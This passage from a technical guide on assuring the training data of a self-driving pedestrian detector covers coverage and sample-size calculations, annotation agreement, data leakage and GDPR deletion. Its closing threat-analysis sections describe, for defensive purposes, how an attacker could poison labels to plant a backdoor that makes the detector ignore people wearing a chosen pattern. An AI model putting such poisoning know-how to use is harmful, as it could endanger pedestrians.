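The team has to choose k, and a low k raises the coverage percentage without improving the dataset. Coverage can also mislead when the gaps cluster. If 225 of the 240 combinations have enough examples, coverage is 94%, but the other 15 could be every combination with a child on an unlit road at night. The requirement should therefore be to report both the percentage and a list of the combinations that fall short.

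A simple measure of balance divides the number of examples in the smallest group by the number in the largest, so that 1 means perfect balance. For accuracy, a team can have experts check a random sample of labels and report the share that are correct. Representativeness is about whether conditions are as common in the data as on the road. If p_i is the share of condition i in the data and q_i its share in real driving, one measure of the mismatch is

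distance = ½ × Σ |p_i − q_i|.

The distance between a dataset and real operation is 0 when each condition has the same share in both, and 1 when they have no conditions in common. If 1% of a dataset is fog and a fifth of driving in the region is in fog, the distance is 0.19. Calculating it requires the real shares, which teams often know only roughly.

In databases, completeness usually means that no fields are empty. A dataset can be complete in that sense, with the time, weather and location recorded for every image, and still contain no images of fog. A requirement for "95% completeness" could therefore refer to either filled fields or coverage of operating conditions.

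No single threshold for any of these measures is right for every system, so each threshold has to follow from the system's safety requirement.

### How many examples 240 combinations need

Suppose tests must show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in each combination. This takes 299 examples without a miss (the rule of three gives about 300), where an example is a separate encounter with a pedestrian, not a single image. Covering all 240 combinations takes 240 × 299 = 71,760 examples, all without a miss.

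The total grows quickly because each new condition multiplies it:

| Conditions on the list | Combinations | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light, weather, road, pedestrian | 240 | 71,760 |
| The same, plus 3 states of the road surface | 720 | 215,280 |
| The same, plus 4 distance bands | 2,880 | 861,120 |
| The same, plus 3 degrees of obstruction | 8,640 | 2,583,360 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. With 240 separate tests at 95% confidence, a detector that misses exactly 1% of pedestrians in every combination would pass about 12 of them by chance. To be 95% confident about all 240 combinations at once, a team needs 844 examples in each, or 202,560 in total.

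Requiring zero misses also rejects good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 examples in one combination, and practically no chance of doing so in all 240. Allowing one miss per combination raises the number of examples needed for each from 299 to 473.

Few projects could collect this much data, especially for rare conditions. The AMLAS guidance has a similar example with 43 road signs, 7 times of day, 7 weather types and 8 degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. It states that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. Developers should identify what is missing and explain why the gaps do not make the system unsafe.

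### Covering fewer combinations

A team can reduce the count by grouping conditions that should affect the detector in the same way. Merging the 4 light levels into 2 and the 5 weather types into 3 leaves 72 combinations and 21,528 examples. Software testers have long used such groups, which they call equivalence classes, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes them among its methods for choosing test cases. An engineer can often confirm that hand-written software treats two inputs the same way by reading the code, but has to guess with a neural network. If a team merges dusk with night and nine in ten of its examples come from dusk, only about 30 of the 299 examples come from night. That is too few to rule out a 9% miss rate at night, even if the detector misses none of them.

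Another approach, combinatorial sampling, keeps all the conditions but tests only some combinations. In a pairwise plan, every pair of values appears in at least one combination, for example fog with a child, or a child with an unlit road. For the four conditions here, 20 well-chosen combinations are enough, because each one covers six pairs. At 299 examples per combination, the total is 5,980 examples instead of 71,760.

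A pairwise plan works well if failures come from one condition or from two together, but it can miss a failure that needs three. Light, weather and pedestrian type can combine in 80 ways, and a plan with 20 combinations covers at most 20 of them, so it may never include a child in fog on an unlit road. Covering every set of three conditions takes 80 combinations and 23,920 examples. A pairwise plan also limits what the team can claim, because the 299 examples of children in fog might all come from city streets in daylight, and the 1% limit would then hold only there.

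| Plan | Combinations | Examples | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 240 | 71,760 | Nothing on the list |
| Every set of three values | 80 | 23,920 | Failures that need four particular values |
| Grouped light and weather | 72 | 21,528 | Differences within a group |
| Every pair of values | 20 | 5,980 | Failures that need three or more particular values |

Experts can identify some of the cases that a sampling plan misses. Hawkins's team asked specialists which combinations are hard for human drivers or had caused problems for earlier automated vehicles, and added images of those, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. For a safety-critical system, combining a pairwise plan with a list of such cases seems a better use of a limited budget than collecting a few images of each of the 240 combinations.

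The team can also shrink the operational design domain. Excluding snow leaves 192 combinations and 57,408 examples. But the car then needs a reliable way to recognise snow and stop using the function, which may well require another learned component with its own data requirements. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model maintains its score of 0.90 only up to a moderate level of artificial haze, and one possible response is to limit how much fog the system may operate in.

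### How much data to train on

The 299 examples per combination are for testing. To estimate how much data the detector needs to learn from, developers can plot a learning curve. They train the same network on increasingly large random portions of the data, measure the errors on the same test data each time, and extend the trend. The curve often looks roughly like this:

error(n) = a × n^(−b) + c,

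where n is the number of training examples, b describes how quickly extra data helps, and c is the error that would remain with any amount of similar data.

Extending the curve too far is risky. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a detector misses 10% of pedestrians after training on 5,000 images and 6% after 20,000. The miss rate should fall to 3% at about 130,000 images if c is zero, but at 320,000 if c is 2%. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly, so the team should take more measurements before it orders a year of recordings. If the requirement is 1.5% and c is 2%, more of the same data will never be enough, and the team has to change the data, the labels, the camera or the network.

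An average curve can also hide how the detector performs in dangerous conditions. If 95% of the images are from daytime, the curve may flatten while the detector is still improving quickly at night. A separate curve for each dangerous condition shows where additional images would help most.

Pai calculates a dataset size from a statistical inequality instead. To estimate an error rate to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, a team needs

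n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

independent samples. His sign detector may miss 12.4% of images at most and has to achieve 10% in tests. He takes half of that gap as the margin, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ at 1 in 1,000, which gives 26,393 samples. Unlike the 71,760 examples above, this number is for the average over all conditions. Requiring the same precision in each of 240 combinations would take more than 6 million samples.

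The formula is probably not suitable for sizing training data, although Pai suggests it is. In this simple form, it applies to a finished model and data not used to train it. Other results do cover training data, but they have to account for every model that training could have produced, and for large networks their bounds tend to be too loose to use.

### What MLEAP found

The most thorough attempt to measure completeness and representativeness in practice was MLEAP, a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project's slides (EASA, 2024) define a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the real inputs.

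A team can't expect one dataset to score highly on both completeness and representativeness. A dataset with 299 examples of each of the 240 combinations is complete, but it contains children on unlit roads in fog as often as adults on city streets in sunshine. A dataset that matches real traffic may contain almost no children in fog. The team can resolve this conflict by writing separate requirements for separate datasets.

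In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and tested about 20. They concluded that none of them isolates even a few of the factors that influence these properties. All of them gave fuzzy results that experts had to interpret, and no single method was enough for any particular problem.

One useful method searches combinations of categories for the largest patterns that the data doesn't adequately cover, so it would report "no children on unlit roads" instead of listing 15 separate gaps. It works best with a small number of categories, and its results depend on how many examples the team counts as enough.

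Another test used photographs of damage to aircraft. The training set had 3,659 images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. Adding altered copies of existing images made the data denser but less varied. The network's internal activity followed the same trends as before, which suggested that the network was learning nothing from the copies. A completeness measure that only counts images would have shown a clear improvement. An open-source tool flagged 7.7% of the dent images as blurry and 3.9% as near-duplicates, but people still had to check the images it flagged. The tool worked properly only for classification tasks and depended heavily on already having a good model.

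The researchers wanted to measure completeness for air traffic control recordings by comparing what the speakers said. They tried four ways of representing speech as numbers, but none captured the meaning.

MLEAP also tested mathematical guarantees of how well a model will perform on new data. The guarantees were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which most camera systems use. So as of 2024, aviation had no measurement that could replace a written list of conditions and an expert who checks the data against it.

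### Deriving the conditions from recordings

If experts struggle to list the operating conditions, a team could try to extract them from recordings of real operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space whose axes are quantities such as speed and altitude. Every point gives its surroundings a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance, and the method combines the scores:

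score(x) = 1 − Π (1 − score_i(x)).

A new condition x belongs to the domain if its combined score is above a threshold, which the team sets using held-out recordings. The team can use points known to be outside the domain to move the boundary inward.

The method can represent gaps in the data that simpler methods miss. For instance, the tightest convex boundary around the recordings also encloses any hole in the middle. When the researchers removed a region from data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% when it had examples of points to exclude.

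The method was also tested on the collision-avoidance system's vertical and horizontal components, whose true domains were known. More than 99% of the conditions it accepted were in the domain, compared with 74% to 79% if it had accepted every condition. But it recognised only about 46% to 66% of the conditions in the domain, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it.

Such errors are cautious, but they can make a system much less useful. The more serious problem is that recordings can include unsafe conditions, which, as Christensen and colleagues point out, stay in the domain unless someone marks them as outside it. Checking whether a dataset covers a domain derived from it is also circular, because the check is almost guaranteed to pass. The method is more useful for checking a list of conditions that experts wrote independently, since each disagreement points to either a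 condition they forgot or a missing recording.

### Conditions missing from the list

The main limit of data requirements is that they cover only the conditions someone has thought of. A dataset can cover all 240 combinations and meet every threshold without including anyone on crutches, because crutches are not on the list. A larger dataset doesn't solve this by itself. It may happen to include a few people on crutches, but if the labels don't record the crutches, nobody will notice how often the detector misses those people.

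Deriving the domain from recordings does not remove the limit either. It can reveal a combination of speed and altitude that the experts overlooked, but people still choose which quantities define the domain, and they can choose only from those that were recorded.

Developers can extend and improve the list by studying accident reports, asking people who use crutches or wheelchairs, and looking for common features in the detector's mistakes. They will still discover some conditions only when a car encounters them on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires a dataset process that can incorporate problems observed after release.

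## Controlling datasets from collection to verification

A team can write good data requirements and still train on bad data, so it needs to check the data at every step. Files go missing during copying, annotators misread their instructions, and images from one drive appear in both the training and verification data.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, apply ISO/PAS 8800 to this work. The specification gives a dataset its own V-model. The team writes dataset requirements, designs the dataset and builds it, then verifies it against the requirements, validates it for its intended use, and maintains it after release. ISO/PAS 8800 also names nine properties from which to derive further requirements. Accuracy, correctness, completeness and representativeness overlap with the AMLAS properties. The other five mostly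 concern how the team handles the data:

- independence: no information leaks from one dataset to another
- integrity: nothing has corrupted the data
- temporality: the data are not out of date
- traceability: people can reconstruct where the data came from and how the team used them
- verifiability: people can check all of this objectively.

For a pedestrian detector, the steps could look like this:

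| Step | What goes in | Record that comes out | What typically goes wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Data requirements, routes, calibrated cameras | Log of time, place, weather and settings for each drive | Drives miss required conditions | Running count of examples per condition |
| Cleaning | Raw recordings | List of removed files, with reasons | Filters delete hard but valid images | Removal rate per condition |
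| Annotation | Clean images, labelling instructions | Labels, annotator, version of the instructions | Missed pedestrians, inconsistent boxes | Double labelling, expert samples |
| Splitting | Labelled images with drive and place | List assigning each drive to one dataset | Near-copies in two datasets | Search for shared drives, places and similar images |
| Approval | Datasets, check results, open problems | Decision naming the exact version and permitted use | The team trains on a different version | Comparison of the training files with the approved list |
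| Storage | Approved version | Inventory and access log | Corruption, unrecorded edits | Hashes, trial restoration from backup |
| Maintenance | Corrections, new recordings | New version with a list of changes | A correction reaches only some copies | Rerun of all earlier checks |
| Retirement | Retention dates, deletion requests | Log of deletions and affected models | Copies survive in backups | Search of every listed copy |

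### Looking for failures before they happen

ISO/PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four established methods for this:

- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement. "No" applied to night-time pedestrians prompts the team to ask what happens if there are none.
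- Fault tree analysis starts from an accident, such as a car that fails to brake, and works back to possible causes in the data.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a possible fault, such as a wrong label, and works forward to its effects.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions, such as retraining on data whose mix of conditions has shifted.

The paper recommends using all four methods because HAZOP and STPA find broad problems early, while the other two examine details. A small team would probably get the most from a HAZOP of its requirements and an FMEA of its process.

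Abbaspour and colleagues also work through examples of dataset checks. One requirement is that the dataset contain at least 10,000 annotated images. A trial dataset of 11,000 images fails because 1,500 of them skipped annotation, leaving only 9,500. Another requirement covers pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, and its trial cases include pedestrians who are 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1% hidden.

Such trials show that the checking software applies the limit correctly, but not that the limit is right. Annotators can't judge to a tenth of a percent how much of a person is hidden. More seriously, a 70% cap on how much of a person can be hidden would exclude someone who has only begun to step out from behind a parked van.

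### One row of a failure analysis

Factories use a process failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find how each production step could go wrong. In *The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply this method to machine learning. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Their pipeline has eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest, validate and preprocess the data, train, tune, analyse, deploy and validate the model, and analyse feedback. For each step, they list possible failures and known countermeasures.

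The team rates each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to escape notice), and multiplies the ratings into a risk priority number. Here is a row for the pedestrian detector, with illustrative ratings from 1 to 10:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | 10, validate the model |
| Failure | The team tests the model on data that depend on the training data |
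| Cause | A script assigned single frames to datasets at random |
| Effect | The detector scores well, then misses pedestrians on unfamiliar streets |
| Rating before | 9 × 7 × 8 = 504 |
| Countermeasure | A separate team collects verification data on other roads, and a script searches for overlaps |
| Rating after | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 |

Severity stays at 9 because the countermeasure makes the failure rarer and easier to notice, but no less deadly if it happens. Multiplying the ratings can therefore be misleading, since a nuisance rated 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 now outranks a failure that could kill someone. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the product with a priority table that gives severity the most weight, and a team using Torc's template would benefit from doing the same.

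The template also has no separate step for annotation, although annotation is a major source of errors. It puts deployment before validation, an order that a safety-critical project should reverse for anything that customers will use. It suggests a data quality check as the countermeasure for delays in importing data, but this would not shorten the delays. Schmitt and colleagues left a worked demonstration to a later publication, so their paper does not establish that the method finds failures that teams would otherwise miss.

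### Collecting and cleaning

The simplest check on data collection is to compare the number of records sent with the number received. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network for safety engineers, lists the Covid-19 test results that Excel deleted without warning among its data-related incidents. In autumn 2020, nearly 16,000 positive tests were missing from the UK's daily figures because an old file format had reached its row limit. Comparing row counts would have caught this on the first day.

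Recordings from several sensors can also be complete but misaligned. If the camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds behind the radar's, a car at 70 km/h travels almost 2 metres in that time, and every pedestrian's recorded distance is wrong by that much. Schmitt and colleagues recommend time stamps and comparisons between sensors, which can also reveal a dirty lens or a camera that has moved. They also warn about late collection. If a request for winter scenes reaches the drivers in April, the team may get the number of images it asked for, but without winter conditions.

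Cleaning can do harm because the images that look worst are often the ones the detector most needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a blur filter removes 4,000 of a dataset's 100,000 images, including 1,200 of its 2,000 images of rain at night. The filter has removed only 4% of the dataset but 60% of the images showing that condition. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) describes a similar oversight in a 2020 hazard study. The participants had considered how a system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time.

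### Measuring whether annotators agree

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 4* (2024), known as ISO/IEC 5259-4, covers labelling from the written specification, through roles, tools and task assignment, to quality checks and revision. The specification matters most for ambiguous cases, such as whether to mark a reflection in a shop window, a person on a poster or a cyclist pushing a bicycle, because without guidance each annotator will decide differently.

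To find out whether the instructions work, two annotators can label the same images without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they judge whether each of 1,000 small image sections shows a pedestrian, with these illustrative results:

| | B: pedestrian | B: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 60 | 25 |
| A: no pedestrian | 15 | 900 |

They agree on 96% of the sections. But most sections show no pedestrian, so even random answers would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

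κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance if each annotator gave the same share of "pedestrian" answers, but at random. A answers "pedestrian" for 8.5% of the sections and B for 7.5%, so

p_e = 0.085 × 0.075 + 0.915 × 0.925 ≈ 0.853

κ = (0.96 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.73.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.73 reflects a problem that is easy to miss in the 96% figure. At least one annotator saw a pedestrian in 100 sections, but the annotators agreed on only 60 of those.

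Kappa also depends on how common pedestrians are. If each annotator had marked half the sections, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. A company therefore shouldn't copy a threshold from another project without checking that the two datasets are similar.

Boxes around pedestrians need a different measure, usually the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If two annotators draw same-sized boxes offset sideways by 2 pixels, this ratio is 0.96 for a nearby pedestrian 100 pixels wide, but only 0.67 for a distant one 10 pixels wide. A single threshold for all distances would either accept sloppy boxes around nearby pedestrians or reject careful ones around distant pedestrians.

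Two annotators can agree on a wrong label because they follow the same bad instruction or overlook the same person in dark clothing. Teams can catch some of these errors by secretly mixing in images that experts have already labelled. Tired annotators also miss more, so label quality is one reason to follow the principle in ISO/IEC's final draft of part 4 that organisations should protect annotators' health and well-being.

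Many companies now use a model to draft the labels. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research in which this cut manual effort by about a third, with nearly the same accuracy. But annotators may accept a wrong draft because it looks plausible. If both the drafting model and the annotator miss a pedestrian, the detector learns to treat that person as background. Annotators should therefore label a random sample without seeing the drafts.

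### Label errors in well-known test sets

Researchers long treated the labels of standard test sets as correct. In 2020, Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow checked a popular open self-driving car dataset from the online school Udacity. He found errors or omissions in 4,986 of its 15,000 images, including hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians.

A year later, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) examined ten widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with at least 6% wrong in ImageNet's validation set. On the mislabelled images, simpler models could overtake more complex ones once the labels were corrected. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in a newer test set too, estimating that they affected about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a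 leading test of language models.

Driving datasets may have improved since 2020, but it is hard to tell. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed the papers that introduced three of the best-known datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and found no measured rate of label errors in any of the papers, so a company that uses such data has to measure the rate itself.

Even a low rate of labelling errors matters for verification. The test for a miss rate below 1% requires the detector to find 299 pedestrians without a miss. If 1% of the labels mark a pedestrian where there is none, even a perfect detector has only a 5% chance of passing. Someone will notice these errors when reviewing the supposed misses, and correct the labels. Missing labels are worse, because if annotators overlooked a pedestrian, the test doesn't count a miss when the detector overlooks that person too. Annotators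 and detectors tend to overlook the same people, those who are distant, partly hidden or in the dark, so missing labels make the detector look better where it is weakest. To find missing labels, annotators have to search a sample of images again, including images with no labels.

### How information leaks into verification data

A detector can also get an undeservedly high score if its training data includes images very similar to those in the verification data. A common mistake is to split video by frame. If a script randomly assigns 80% of frames to training and 20% to verification, the chance that at least one of a verification frame's two neighbours is in the training data is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. At 30 frames a second, that neighbour was taken only a thirtieth of a second earlier or later and is almost identical.

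The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps each drive within a single dataset. But grouping by drive isn't enough if cars return to the same streets. Lilja and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, studied systems that draw a map of the road from camera and lidar data. In the nuScenes dataset, more than 80% of the validation and test samples came from within 5 metres of a training sample. When the researchers separated the data by place, some systems lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy score, because they had partly memorised the roads. Memorising a street would help a pedestrian detector less, but the detector could still learn that a particular bus stop usually has people at it.

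Teams may also need to group data by person and vehicle, for example if the same colleagues play pedestrians in every staged scene. They should split the data before they create altered copies of images, or a mirrored version of a verification image may end up in training. A script can then look for remaining near-copies by comparing the images' perceptual hashes, which are short codes that change little when an image changes slightly. This will not find the same street photographed in different weather.

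Grouped splits limit the evidence for conditions recorded on only a few drives. If all the snow images come from two drives, the team can put one drive in each dataset, but its claims about snow are then based on a single drive. The solution is to record more drives in snow.

Abbaspour and colleagues found no evidence of independence in the papers on nuScenes and the Waymo dataset, and only partial evidence for KITTI. A company therefore can't rely on the published splits of these datasets for a safety claim without checking them, although the finding doesn't prove that all three leak.

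Information can leak through people as well as through files. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) also keep the verification data from the developers. Access controls should enforce this by letting developers submit a model and receive a result without being able to open the images.

Even if developers see only the test results, repeated submissions can reveal which models happen to do well on the test examples. Suppose they submit 20 models that each miss 5% of pedestrians, and the testers use 1,000 examples. By luck, the best of the 20 will appear to miss only about 3.7%. This figure assumes that the models' errors are unrelated. In practice they overlap, which makes the effect smaller. The testers should therefore limit and record submissions. When a model fails, they can report the condition in which it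 failed, such as fog, without releasing the images. If developers need to see the images, those images become development data and the testers have to collect new ones.

### Approving, storing and changing a dataset

SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 5259-3, requires an organisation to have processes for analysing, resolving and closing data quality issues, to document the closed issues, and to escalate those that the team can't close. A team can also close an issue by narrowing the project, for example by excluding fog from the operational design domain. The organisation also has to record people's skills, which would help an auditor judge whether those who labelled medical scans were qualified.

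The standard divides a dataset's life into eight stages, from the first idea to decommissioning, and assigns records to each. It also covers configuration and change management throughout. But it is meant for any organisation and does not define detailed methods or metrics, so each company has to choose its own. ISO/IEC 5259-4 adds a process for carrying out the work, which can result in formal approval to use the data in a particular project. Limiting approval to one project is useful because data good enough for a parking aid may be unsuitable for emergency braking.

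The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance instead starts from harm. It lists 24 properties of data, and the team identifies which risks would follow from losing each one. The more the data contribute to a risk, the more rigorous the evidence has to be, much as with integrity levels. Some properties are easy to forget, such as "suppression", which means nobody should ever use the data again. If a team finds that a batch of images has the wrong labels, it has to keep that batch out of every future training run, including runs by colleagues who already have a copy.

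The 2026 edition also adds the principle that the assurance must hold through every change, reuse and new purpose. Compressing images to save storage is one such change. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using the same compression settings for all datasets and comparing models trained on the original and compressed versions. Teams should make that comparison separately for distant pedestrians, because a person 10 pixels wide may disappear while the average score hardly changes.

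### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

After a crash, investigators may want the exact images used to train a detector years earlier. But a recognisable pedestrian's image is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids companies to keep such data longer than their purpose requires and in many cases lets people demand deletion. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's list includes both an audit trail of changes and the ability to delete data permanently, so each project has to decide how to reconcile them.

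The right to deletion has exceptions, for instance when a law requires a company to keep the data or when the company needs the data for legal claims. A voluntary standard probably does not count as such a law. A company can rely on the legal claims exception to keep some recordings, such as those of a crash, but would struggle to justify keeping every image of every passer-by in case of a lawsuit.

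Many companies blur faces and number plates before the images enter the dataset. If nobody can be identified, the GDPR no longer applies, although clothing and location can sometimes still identify people. Replacing names with codes is weaker, because anyone with the key can reverse it, and the result is still personal data under the regulation. Blurring also creates a safety risk, because a detector trained only on blurred faces may learn to recognise pedestrians by the blur and miss real people, whose faces aren't blurred. The team should test for this on a small set of unblurred images, kept under strict access rules with an early deletion date.

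When the company must delete an image, it can keep a record of the conditions the image showed, the checks it passed and the date of deletion, as long as the record doesn't identify the person. An auditor can still confirm the counts but can't check whether the label was right, so it helps to have an independent reviewer check the labels before any deletions and to keep the results.

Deletions can also undermine a test result. If a team has exactly 299 clean examples for a condition and deletes 9 of them, the remaining 290 only support a miss rate below 1.03%, so the team can no longer make the 1% claim. Collecting a few dozen spare examples is an easy precaution. A company may need its verification data for longest, so it can also film people who have agreed in writing to long-term use, although staged scenes are less varied than real streets.

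Deleting an image doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that authorities must assess case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. A detector that outputs only bounding boxes is unlikely to reveal anyone's identity, so a company can usually make a good argument for keeping it in service. But the company can no longer reproduce that model exactly from the remaining data, and the record of the baseline should say so.

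## Threat analysis of the data, training and model

Dataset checks mostly catch mistakes, and an attacker can design a corruption that gets past them. Double labelling, for example, catches most careless errors, but not a label that someone changes after both annotators have finished. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes poisoning as a search for a limited set of changes that do the most damage while keeping the dataset statistically close to the original. A team therefore also needs a threat analysis, a structured search for what an attacker could target, how, how easily and with what harm.

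*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021), the main standard for threat analysis in cars, places the first analysis in the concept phase, before the team designs the individual parts. In this phase, the team also makes decisions about data that it can't easily reverse. For example, if it chooses a labelling tool that doesn't record who changed each label, nobody can reconstruct that history after a year of annotation.

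### From assets to risks

The analysis has seven steps, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, summarise:

1. List the assets (things worth protecting) and what matters about each, usually its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Describe the damage scenarios, meaning the harm to road users if that property is lost.
2. Describe threat scenarios, the ways in which someone could compromise the property and cause the damage.
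3. Rate the impact of each damage scenario from negligible to severe, for safety, finances, operation and privacy.
4. Work out attack paths, the actions an attacker would have to take.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

For the development of a pedestrian detector, the list of assets could start like this:

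| Asset | What has to hold | What an attacker could do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | They stay as the reviewers accepted them | Change labels or add images | The detector overlooks people with a chosen pattern on their clothes |
| Annotation contractor's account | Only authorised annotators use it | Log in with a stolen password | The same, by a route outside the company |
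| Training code | The code that runs is the code that engineers reviewed | Alter a software library it relies on | A backdoor, although every image is clean |
| Model file | Cars run the tested model, and outsiders can't copy it | Replace or steal the file | A different detector, or a thief who can study its weaknesses at leisure |
| Update channel | Cars accept approved models and receive them on time | Send a false update or block a real one | A bad detector reaches the whole fleet, or a known fault stays in it |

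*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the common approach of starting from a general-purpose network that somebody else trained. When developers do this, the downloaded network belongs in the threat analysis too.

A threat analysis can easily omit assets such as the training pipeline. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines hazard and threat analysis for camera perception. It identifies six assets but analyses only three, excluding the training pipeline on the grounds that the weaknesses of neural networks do not affect it directly. Yet in one of its threat scenarios, which it rates as highly feasible, an attacker uploads manipulated images into the training data. Those images would have to enter through the pipeline, so an analysis that excludes it can't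 show where to stop them.

### One threat worked through

Suppose the team analyses the contractor's account. The ratings here are illustrative:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset and property | Labelled images, integrity |
| Damage scenario | The car does not brake for a pedestrian wearing a certain pattern |
| Impact | Severe (safety) |
| Threat scenario | Someone changes labels so that the detector learns to ignore people with the pattern |
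| Attack path | Get an annotator's password, change labels after the review, wait until the team trains and releases the model |
| Feasibility | Medium (17 points) |
| Risk value | 4 |
| Treatment | Reduce |

The 17 points come from one of the standard's three example methods. It adds up how much an attack requires of the attacker, so more points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points on the standard's example scale | This attack |
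|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | 0 |

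Up to 13 points count as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. For severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk of 2 at very low feasibility, 3 at low, 4 at medium and 5 at high. The matrix in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) shows that each value is one lower for major impact.

To reduce the risk, the team writes a cybersecurity goal, for example that the detector trains only on labels that reviewers accepted. If any change to an accepted label needs a second person's approval, the rating for window of opportunity changes to "difficult". This raises the sum to 23, which lowers feasibility to low and the risk to 3. The team could also avoid this particular risk by labelling all images itself, although its own employees have accounts too. If it retains the remaining risk, it has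 to record why.

All this helps only if the attacker has no easier route. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility among them. If anyone in the office can overwrite the label files, the risk may be 5 however well the contractor protects its passwords. Breier and Hou say one path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. The team should close the dominating path first and then rate the others again. For example, it should restrict access to the label files before studying complex attacks on the training algorithm.

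### Training servers outside the standard's scope

Strictly speaking, most of this example falls outside ISO/SAE 21434, which applies to the electronics and software in series-production vehicles. Teams may consider external systems such as back-end servers, but these are not in scope, and a training server is an external system.

Krzeszewski (2025) reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that the next edition would keep the same scope and only refer to other standards for external systems. Krzeszewski, who co-convenes the working group, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

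The current edition still gives a company two reasons to examine its pipeline. One objective is to show that the tools a company uses do not harm cybersecurity, and training software is arguably one of those tools. The standard also requires customers and suppliers to agree on who does what security work, which could cover an annotation contractor. But a company could probably comply without analysing its training data, so a customer concerned about poisoning should ask for that analysis explicitly.

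### Which attacks strike during development

A team can only analyse attacks that it knows about. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a classification by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also known as AI 100-2. It treats generative models separately. For predictive models, such as a pedestrian detector, the main classes are:

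| Attack | What the attacker does | When it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or changes training examples, to make the model useless, to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, or to plant a backdoor | Development |
| Clean-label poisoning | Does the same without control over the labels | Development |
| Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters directly, for example at a supplier | Development |
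| Evasion | Changes what the finished model receives, for example with stickers on a stop sign | Use |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that slow the model down | Use |
| Privacy attack | Questions the model to learn about its training data or to copy it | Use |

Backdoors span both stages, because a backdoor planted during training does nothing until its trigger appears in use.

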